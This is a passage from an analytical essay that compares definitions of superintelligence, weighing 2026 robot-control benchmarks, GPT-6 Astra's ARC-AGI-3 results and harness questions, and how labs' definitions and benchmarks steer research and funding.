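LeCun rounded this to 50 times as much data for the four-year-old. The ratio depends heavily on how much data a nerve fibre carries, which he later estimated at 1 byte per second. That estimate cuts the child's total to about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A model trained on 3 × 10¹³ tokens of 3 bytes each gets 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about the same amount.

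A byte count also doesn't measure how much there is to learn from the data. By the 2024 figures, a child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in 72 gigabytes and learns almost nothing. LeCun replies that self-supervised learning works better with repetitive data. But people who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data and can still become scientists. And V-JEPA 2 trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it often failed to grasp a cup. The quantity of visual data doesn't explain human intelligence or the clumsiness of robots. A better explanation may be that a child chooses what to touch and sees what happens, which text and recorded video don't allow.

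In a July 2026 post, LeCun wrote that robots still fall short of a house cat. A cat can jump onto a shelf it has never seen and land between the ornaments. The robots' bodies are probably not the main problem, since AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026) describes humanoids that sprint, dance and do backflips on command. Getting a robot to work out what to do in a place nobody has prepared it for is harder. But no definition would make a cat superintelligent, and a machine could match a cat at everything and still be useless to science. The comparison identifies an ability that machines lack but does not show that a superintelligence must have it.

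### The case for leaving it out

Stephen Hawking did much of his work in physics while almost completely paralysed. If physical skill were part of intelligence, he would have become less intelligent as his muscles failed, and few people believe he did.

LeCun could answer that Hawking had a physically active childhood, and so had already formed his model of the physical world. Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy are harder for LeCun to explain, because they never learn to walk unaided yet typically develop ordinary intelligence. But they can see, hear and touch, so their case isn't evidence that a mind can develop without any physical experience.

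The analogy with disability is a good reason to ignore strength, speed and the number of fingers, but a weaker reason to ignore how well a system controls its body. Hawking couldn't move because signals from his brain didn't reach his muscles. A language model that keeps dropping plates while connected to a working robot has a body but can't control it, which looks much more like a failure of intelligence.

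The other argument for excluding physical skill is that a system confined to a computer could still have major consequences. It could prove theorems, write software, design drugs and plan experiments for people to carry out. A definition meant to help people prepare for such a system shouldn't require physical skill. Relying on people for laboratory work would slow the system down, but much of the delay in testing a drug comes from waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond, and a robot would have to wait for them too.

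### Robots in factories, laboratories and simulated homes

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of network that turns camera images and language instructions into movements. The company tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers. A separate reasoning model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

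The 96% is hard to interpret. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), points out that DeepMind didn't disclose how many trials it ran, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. If 96% is the rate for single brackets, a robot filling a kit of 20 would get the whole kit right only 44% of the time unless it corrected its mistakes. If it is the rate for whole kits of 20, the robot handled about 99.8% of the brackets correctly.

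In the laboratory, DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquids. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the type of task, but a large relative gain can start from a low base. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous model unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, and tied a rubbish bag 44% of the time. Even if the new model doubled the 36%, it would still fail to screw in more than one bulb in four. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, nevertheless advertises "human-level dexterity".

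Gemini Robotics 2.5 is made for robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) instead tested general language models, which worked as coding agents to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

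Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, and these tasks accounted for 30 of its 61 successes. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. This is roughly what Moravec's paradox predicts, since the models managed arithmetic but struggled with household chores. The conveyor task fits less well, because it requires precise handling and Astra succeeded every time.

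Every model also walked the robot to its goal each time without disturbing the packages around it. How impressive that is depends on how much of the walking the robot's own software did. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. The model then chooses the direction, and the controller keeps the robot balanced.

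Giving a language model ready-made movements doesn't always help it control a robot. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. When Astra directed the arms from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it chose from predefined movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier test.

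The hardest tasks on real robots remain mostly unsolved. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark called RoboDojo-RC. Each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the delay between an LLM's commands to slow thinking and limited internet speeds. Such delays matter for fast movements, such as a falling cat turning over, which must happen in well under a second.

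| System | Task | Setting | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sorting metal brackets | Two Mercedes-Benz plants | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra, from camera images | Selecting objects, harder test | Real two-armed robot, fixed set-up | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ten household and industrial tasks | Simulation, new rooms | 61% |
| Best language model on RoboDojo-RC | The benchmark's hardest tasks | Real robots | About 10% |

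### Does physical skill come with general ability?

If models became good at controlling robots simply by becoming more intelligent, the choice of definition would matter less, because a system that met a cognitive definition would soon meet a physical one too. Some evidence suggests that they do. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index of robot benchmarks, ahead of every model designed for robots. Across 21 language models, those that were better at coding were usually also better at controlling robots (rank correlation of 0.81), as one would expect, since they control robots by writing code.

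The newest leaders don't fit that pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict. On this index, 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival, so Astra's odds are about nine times what its coding scores predict. By contrast, Google's Gemini models improved at coding without a similar gain in robot rating. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points.

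According to Playground, laboratories have probably been training their newest models specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm it. If so, physical skill is at least partly a separate ability, and a laboratory that skipped the extra training could build a system that was brilliant at desk work but poor at kitchen tasks. The extra training would also have worked very quickly, since the leading system's odds of success on precision tasks rose 21-fold in three months after a year of no measurable progress.

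### New homes, delicate hands and few tries

None of these results comes from a stranger's home. Artificial Analysis changed the rooms between episodes, but the rooms were simulated and contained only the clutter and physics that somebody had programmed into them. The head of the Chinese robot-brain company in AsiaOne's report expects humanoids to carry out most general-purpose tasks from spoken instructions as soon as 2027, but thinks they will take much longer to become useful around the house.

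Dexterity is hard to forecast because even experts misjudge which tasks require it. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Robots with only cameras learned both tasks after more video demonstrations. That success doesn't show how they would handle a wet plate or a tangled sheet, and the failures with dishes and laundry in simulation suggest that general models are still far from handling such tasks well.

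Learning from a few tries matters most to people who define intelligence by the speed of learning. According to Scientific American, a person usually steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. Adapting to a new body can be quicker. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that one of its models can adjust to a completely new robot with a few hours of data. Five practice episodes are closer to what a person would need, but to measure how much a model learned from them, one has to compare its score afterwards with the score of the same model without practice.

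*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a case where improvement over a few attempts was easier to see. An OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. After five iterations, the result was very good. This is encouraging, but it is only one painting, and the employee posted it online because it had gone well.

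### Facts and scope

Evidence can settle whether a system must learn by moving and handling things before it can outperform experts at cognitive work. Language models are evidence against such a requirement, because they have produced new mathematical proofs while still failing at household chores. Physical experience may still make learning faster or more reliable. Evidence can also settle whether physical skill follows from general ability or needs separate training. Playground's figures suggest that it needs separate training, but the answer would be much clearer if laboratories published what they trained their models on.

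Whether a definition of superintelligence includes physical skill should depend on what the definition is for. No experiment can settle whether a system that outperforms every expert at desk work but can't do laundry is superintelligent, because that is a choice of scope. Someone predicting progress in mathematics or attacks on software can leave physical skill out, but someone predicting the future wages of cleaners, nurses and builders has to include it.

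Those who include physical skill can avoid penalising a system for its body by having a person operate the same robot by remote control, with the same cameras and time limit. If the person can load a dishwasher and the system can't, the system lacks a skill, but if neither can, the robot's hardware isn't good enough for the task.

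## How one model fares under each definition: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Newer versions have followed, but Astra is still a useful test case because, within days of its release, people inside and outside the company judged it by different definitions and reached different conclusions.

### What OpenAI said

At a launch-day press briefing, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that if people looked back in a couple of years and asked when AGI was created, "it might be about this model". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

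OpenAI's own position is less clear. Franzen attributed to OpenAI the claim that Astra probably marks the onset of AGI, but Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, reports that the company isn't officially calling the model AGI. When a journalist asked Brockman about this, he replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announces "a new generation of intelligence".

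Brockman had been vaguer before the launch. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment that everyone would recognise.

Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed AGI in a podcast interview, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* quotes him calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and saying that it is "sort of" here, or "close, at least". He saw no significance in declaring AGI and said that people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

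A ramp doesn't define superintelligence unless someone specifies which point on it counts, though it is a reasonable picture of how abilities grow. Altman used a more specific standard at a preview for customers, where he said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters" and called that "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). This is close to Hughes and colleagues' idea that a superintelligence must keep making discoveries.

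Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, agreed with Altman that AGI is a marketing term. He told Information Age that the term still matters to OpenAI, which has to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

### ARC Prize's results

Brockman pointed to Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions on which the best models had scored below 1% in March. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, with two different harnesses:

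| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve the game, but the model selects what to write in its notes, and only those notes carry over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit in the context window.

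With the standard harness, Astra is like a player who forgets everything after each turn except what is in a notebook. The adapter lets it remember. On the combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast, presumably because Astra didn't have to keep working out the same things.

ARC Prize also compared the number of actions Astra took with a human baseline, which comes from tests of about 500 members of the public not selected for puzzle skill. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The benchmark's score gives little credit for beating the baseline, so a score near 100% doesn't show how large the margin was.

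Once the best models work out a game's rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even after they learned to finish the games.

Astra learned the games from less experience than people needed, but at a much higher price. If the test used the same number of games as the launch results, 55, the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each one they completed. It also estimated that the energy a player's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. Chollet's measure counts experience and ignores computing costs, so it favours Astra here. Goldfeder and colleagues' measure could favour either Astra or people, depending on what counts as speed.

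### Which score measures the model?

After the launch, Astra's most widely shared score was 99.9%, often shown beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large difference. TNW's own launch coverage had also compared 99.9% with 7.8%.

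TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum effort. It concludes that the top score came from an assembled system rather than from the model OpenAI sells. But any developer can use the adapter's features through OpenAI's API, so customers can assemble much the same system.

The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models because the conditions are equal. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since ARC Prize's human players could remember what they had seen and thought a minute earlier without having to write it down. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That is a sensible requirement for a system that has to manage its own notes over a long project, but it is stricter than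 what the human players faced.

A harness can also contain help with the task itself. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. According to Franzen, Nvidia's perfect score covered the 25 public games, which developers can study in advance. A harness that developers improved by studying those games might give the model information about how a particular game works, which preserving the model's memory does not.

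Under a capability definition, only what the whole system can do counts, so there is no need to separate the model from its harness. Brockman took this view in the Stratechery interview. He said that a system's ability to learn from its users and adapt to their needs matters, and that whether it stores memories in its network or on a scratchpad is a detail. Under a learning definition the harness matters more, because any hints it contains are prior knowledge that the system did not acquire by itself.

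### World models in shorthand

ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models. With the standard harness, Astra kept notes on where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do, using a shorthand it made up as it played. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", means that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving the game's coloured mechanisms in a certain order. Other models had written similar notes, but Astra's were denser and more precise.

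In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding its way, added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats these results separately because the human players didn't have these tools.

Astra's play in the maze game is better evidence of a usable world model than most of the experiments on small networks, because Astra checked its model against events and extended it when new rules appeared. This is very close to what Yuan and Chua ask for in their Game Test.

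Supporters of world models can take the result as confirmation that modelling a situation and planning within the model is a good way to handle something new. But it is awkward for those who, like LeCun, think LLMs are the wrong route, because Astra came out of work on LLMs. Supporters of the general-ability view can say their definition never needed to include world models, since the games rewarded good world models and a system that scored well turned out to build them.

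The games suited this approach unusually well, though. A grid of coloured cells with fixed rules is easy to describe in symbols, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. LeCun designed JEPA for unpredictable video, which is much harder to describe this way. Astra's notes on the games don't show that it could model less predictable physical events, such as a wet plate slipping out of a robot's hand.

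### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra met the efficiency condition in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but these cover a small part of "any skill". They have fixed rules and definite endings, which much of life lacks. ARC Prize said when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra's result. It called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" and is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

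Walsh raised a similar objection in comments to Information Age. He said ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of human intelligence, and that he was confident Astra would fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. One such failure would disqualify Astra under a definition that requires human-level performance at everything, but not under the OpenAI Charter's, which covers only "most" valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised the Charter's definition, saying it relies on a value judgement about which work is valuable and puts economic output ahead of care, responsibility and ethical judgement.

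For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser spoke to three researchers whose standards differ even more. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. He considers the first LLMs general because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even though they were barely articulate. On his view, Astra is a more capable version of a kind of system that was already general.

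Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks today's systems don't qualify. He argues that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people after reading far less. Chollet's correction for prior knowledge contains the same idea. Bach's objection applies to Astra despite its advantage in moves, because Astra had trained on an enormous amount of material before its first game.

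Ben Goertzel, of the SingularityNET Foundation, had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. In Bostrom's terms, he saw some speed superintelligence but no quality superintelligence. He also thought it lacked a creative spark. This is one expert's impression, and Axios reports some evidence against it, which is that Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. It is not clear from that report how much of the new idea came from Astra.

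### Five systems, four definitions

Comparing Astra with other systems requires a definite version of each definition:

- **General ability:** the system outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Valuable work:** it outperforms people at nearly all paid work.
- **World model:** it predicts the results of its possible actions in a very wide range of situations, and uses those predictions to choose better than people do.
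- **Learning speed:** it learns unfamiliar tasks of almost every kind from much less experience than people need.

In the table, "progress" means that a system is a substantial step towards meeting the definition, and "neither" means that it is neither superintelligent nor a substantial step. The verdicts come from applying the definitions, not from the people who proposed them. The main exceptions come from Genewein and colleagues, who say AlphaFold is not an ASI and place AIXI at the far end of their scale of intelligence.

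| | General ability | Valuable work | World model | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Neither | Progress | Neither | Neither |
| Chess engine | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| GPT-6 Astra | Progress | Progress | Progress | Progress |
| JEPA-based robot planner | Neither | Neither | Progress | Progress |
| AIXI | Superintelligent | Neither | Superintelligent | Superintelligent |

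AlphaFold's predictions are valuable work, so it is a step towards a collection of services like Drexler's. Under the Charter's phrase "highly autonomous", this verdict would change to "neither", because AlphaFold is a tool for scientists. It fails the world-model definition because it predicts protein shapes, not the effects of its own actions, and the learning definition because the finished system can't learn a different job.

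None of the definitions counts the chess engine as superintelligent, but the world-model definition excludes it only because of the words "a very wide range of situations". Without them, the engine's perfect model of chess and superhuman planning would make it superintelligent.

V-JEPA 2, a robot planner, fails to grasp a cup about a third of the time, so no employer would pay for it. Most definitions of general ability also leave out physical skill. But it counts as progress under the world-model definition because it could plan movements in unfamiliar laboratories, and under the learning definition because it needed little robot data to do so.

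AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, plans with a world model and starts without knowing any particular task. Its three favourable verdicts assume a sensible reference machine and ignore how much computation AIXI needs. A definition based on paid work can't ignore this, because AIXI would need unlimited computing power and so nobody could employ it. For a reader who asks only what AIXI would do if it existed, the verdict under that definition would be "superintelligent".

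Astra counts as progress under all four definitions, but to very different degrees. It already needs fewer moves than people do in new games. The verdict under the world-model definition is the most open to dispute, because Astra's best models describe simple, predictable worlds. Someone who thinks that only a system trained on video and action can reach superintelligence might call Astra "neither", but they would be judging the best route to superintelligence, not whether Astra has a world model.

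The evidence on paid work is mixed. OpenAI reported that Astra completed 72.6% of a set of computer tasks in about 40 minutes each, while Sol, the older model, completed 65.7% in about 75 minutes each. But in Artificial Analysis' tests, which TNW summarises, Astra scored about 80 Elo points higher than Sol on long office tasks and about 80 points lower on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic importance. On the usual Elo scale, an 80-point gap means the better model wins about 61% of direct comparisons, so Sol would have won most comparisons on the second benchmark.

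The results differ most between learning and general ability. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, up from Sol's 7.8%, but both models scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

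## How the chosen definition directs research

A definition of superintelligence affects research most directly through the choice of tests, because people who accept a definition look for tests that match it. A manager deciding whether to fund more work of the kind that produced Astra could have decided either way, depending on whether they trusted ARC-AGI-3 or the Intelligence Index.

### From a definition to a budget

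Chollet's definition has directed research through the ARC-AGI puzzles, which he released to measure intelligence as he defined it. Developers who wanted high scores generated similar puzzles as training data and looked for training methods that suited the puzzles. A high score brings publicity, which helps a team attract money and staff for more work of the same kind.

The process can also stop early if a definition has no usable test. Nobody can calculate a Legg-Hutter score, so no laboratory competes for one. SAI, the fast-adapting system that Goldfeder and colleagues propose as the field's goal, has no agreed test yet. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026), a study of papers that argue for a position, finds that such papers change research agendas when other researchers can build on them, test against them or dispute something specific. By that standard,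 a definition with a mediocre test may influence research more than a better definition without one.

Some tests are also easier to train for than others. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues write in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that reasoning systems can reliably automate a task if their training data covers the subject well enough and the results can be verified. A puzzle with one right answer can therefore serve as both a test and a source of rewards during training. It is much harder to check automatically whether a system helps people understand their subject, so a definition that emphasised this would probably affect training less, even if it were widely accepted.

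Money doesn't always wait for results, though. Investors sometimes pay for an aim and for the reputation of the person who holds it.

### Six organisations and their aims

Dina reports that LeCun had spent 12 years at Meta when he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. By March 2026 his new company, AMI Labs, had raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the company, then less than three months old, was valued at $3.5 billion before the new investment.

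In its launch statement, AMI (2026) describes its goal as "universally intelligent systems centered on world models". It wants these systems to have lasting memory, to reason and plan, and to be controllable and safe. Its investors include Samsung, Temasek, Toyota's venture fund and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Nvidia also invested, but it sells chips to developers of both world models and LLMs, so its investment is weak evidence that it prefers world models.

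| | Stated aim | What it builds | What would count as progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Intelligent systems centred on world models | World models trained mainly on visual data | Better predictions of what actions will lead to |
| OpenAI | AGI that outperforms people at most valuable work, and superintelligence | General LLMs and agents | Better results on office work, unfamiliar games and open problems |
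| Google DeepMind | A system that can do almost any cognitive task people can | Gemini language models, Genie world models and robot models | More human abilities, and more realistic simulated worlds |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | "Personal superintelligence" that helps people pursue their own goals | General models and personal assistants | More useful help for each person |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" that serves people and stays under their control | General models and specialised systems, for example in medicine | Better results than experts on specific problems |
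| Safe Superintelligence | A safe superintelligence as its only product | Research systems it has said little about | More reliable learning from less experience |

Few of these organisations have named an official measure of success, so the last column is inferred from their aims. Meta's aim comes from a letter Zuckerberg published in July 2025, and Microsoft's from a November 2025 essay by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division. Safe Superintelligence announced its aim when Sutskever and his co-founders started it in June 2024. For OpenAI, *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes both the Charter and a 2025 statement by Altman that the company is "before anything else" a superintelligence research company.

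AMI's aim would lead it to value results that most of the others might ignore. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports on an October 2026 study by LeCun and Randall Balestriero, who concluded that a small model trained on the right data formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. AMI would count that as progress even if the small model were useless as an office assistant.

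AMI has not shown what it will sell. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI has looked at manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that companies in this field may be keeping quiet to stop competitors from copying them or reaching their markets first. Their silence makes it hard to tell how far AMI's different aim will lead to different products.

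Other organisations changed in smaller ways in 2026. OpenAI played down AGI in April and returned to the term in September. Google DeepMind's researchers published work on defining AGI and ASI, and the company released new robot models. Meta began the year without LeCun, its best-known advocate of an alternative to LLMs. Microsoft's new terms with OpenAI let it keep selling general models while it develops its own.

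Google DeepMind's research would suffer least if one definition turned out to be a poor guide, because better language models and better world models would both count as progress towards Hassabis's goal. Its Genie models generate interactive worlds that a person or an AI agent can explore, so they could help train agents as well as being a research goal in themselves.

### What people built for ARC-AGI

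The ARC-AGI series is useful for studying how a target affects research, because much of the work on it is public. Chollet and colleagues report that the 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. Participation was similar to the year before, but the number of papers submitted rose from 47 to 90.

NVARC, the highest-scoring team, solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It trained a network on large numbers of artificial puzzles and used test-time training, in which the network trains further on the examples in a new puzzle before answering it. One would expect people to use such methods when a particular kind of puzzle becomes a target.

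Some entrants tried more unusual ideas. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the best paper prize, has only seven million parameters. It drafts an answer and improves it up to 16 times, and it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC is even smaller, with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random settings, trains only on the puzzle it is solving, and searches for the shortest description that accounts for the examples. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card. Research on such small networks would probably have received much less attention without ARC-AGI.

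In 2025 the large laboratories Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI also reported ARC-AGI scores in their model cards, the documents that describe a new model. But reporting a score doesn't show that a company trained for the test. Even for Gemini 3, which had learned the puzzles' colour code, Chollet and colleagues can't tell how much its exposure to ARC data helped.

The company Poetiq built a harness that repeatedly checks and refines a model's answers. The harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Few people would pay 38 times as much to solve more of these puzzles unless they valued the score itself or hoped to use the method elsewhere.

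When the foundation replaced the puzzles with games, many developers adapted general models to the new task. ARC Prize (2026) reports that all three winners of its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, which closed in June 2026, used general models that anyone can download. The first-place system used Qwen, and the other two used Gemma. The winning system plays by writing and running short programs. Tufa Labs, which built it, found that specially designed tools made it worse and credited most of its gains to better base models and the ability to see images. The third-place system did best with its extra components switched off.

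The winners from 2025 and 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the small networks of 2025 won prizes for ideas and the 2026 systems won for their scores. Even so, they suggest that a test influences which problems people work on more than which methods they use, since the best way to win a prize was still to start with a good LLM, even though the games were new.

### Mathematics as a target

Mathematics has become an even bigger target. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* reports that the AI industry has spent heavily on the idea that proving theorems by machine is the key to more general reasoning. The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports that companies sometimes pay mathematicians about $5,000 for each test problem. The mathematician Abouzaid declined such an offer because he thought there should be a broader, independent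 effort, and he later helped run one called First Proof.

Problems written for benchmarks soon stop being useful as tests. SciLogs' *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* explains that hard questions with short, clean answers are becoming difficult to invent, and that a new benchmark is increasingly unlikely to last a year. Famous open problems avoid this difficulty because no one can have trained a model on the answer, and they make better headlines. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their*, describes companies racing to solve the best-known ones to show what their models can do.

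On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, objected to the race to solve such problems with AI. In a declaration that Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

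Famous problems used to be a good proxy because people could hardly solve one without finding new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. A company that wants only the solution can stop much sooner. The medallists complain that companies rush to announce results without proper write-ups or credit for earlier work, and that large numbers of true-or-false answers could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target.

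Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding matters for a practical reason: people who lack it can't work out what they need to know, so they can't just ask a mathematician or a machine for the right answers. This is a good argument against treating a list of solved problems as the whole of mathematics, but a weaker one against using the list to measure a machine's ability, since a system that proves what no person could prove is still very capable.

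Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two replies to the declaration. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed and that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested. He thinks verified machine proofs give people more to build on. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results. But he thinks nobody should have expected commercial companies to share mathematicians' aims, and he points out that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish, which machines have become very good at producing.

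The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures within five days, but OpenAI did not abandon the target. On 6 October it released solutions to more well-known problems. The Association for Human Mathematics protested in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that OpenAI had ignored the advisory group it claimed as a source of legitimacy. The group's first advice was that companies should not test advanced problems on their internal models.

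These events are strong evidence that companies direct effort toward prominent targets, and that objections from experts don't easily change this. They don't show that a definition of superintelligence was the reason, because a company that cared only about publicity would also want to solve famous problems.

### The case against a single goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field would choose better goals if it gave up AGI as its guiding aim. Because everyone uses the same word, people think they agree when they don't. A vague goal also leads to bad science, because researchers can decide after an experiment what it was evidence for. They say that people disagree in similar ways about the term "superintelligence".

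Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to definitions that present a choice of values as a technical matter, citing Legg and Hutter's as an example. The Legg-Hutter score supports their objection because it depends on a reference machine that somebody has to choose. The word "general" can hide other choices. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of it in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system can do, the variety of its data and its ability to handle cases unlike those in training. A team that promises generality can put off deciding which of these it needs and whom the system is for.

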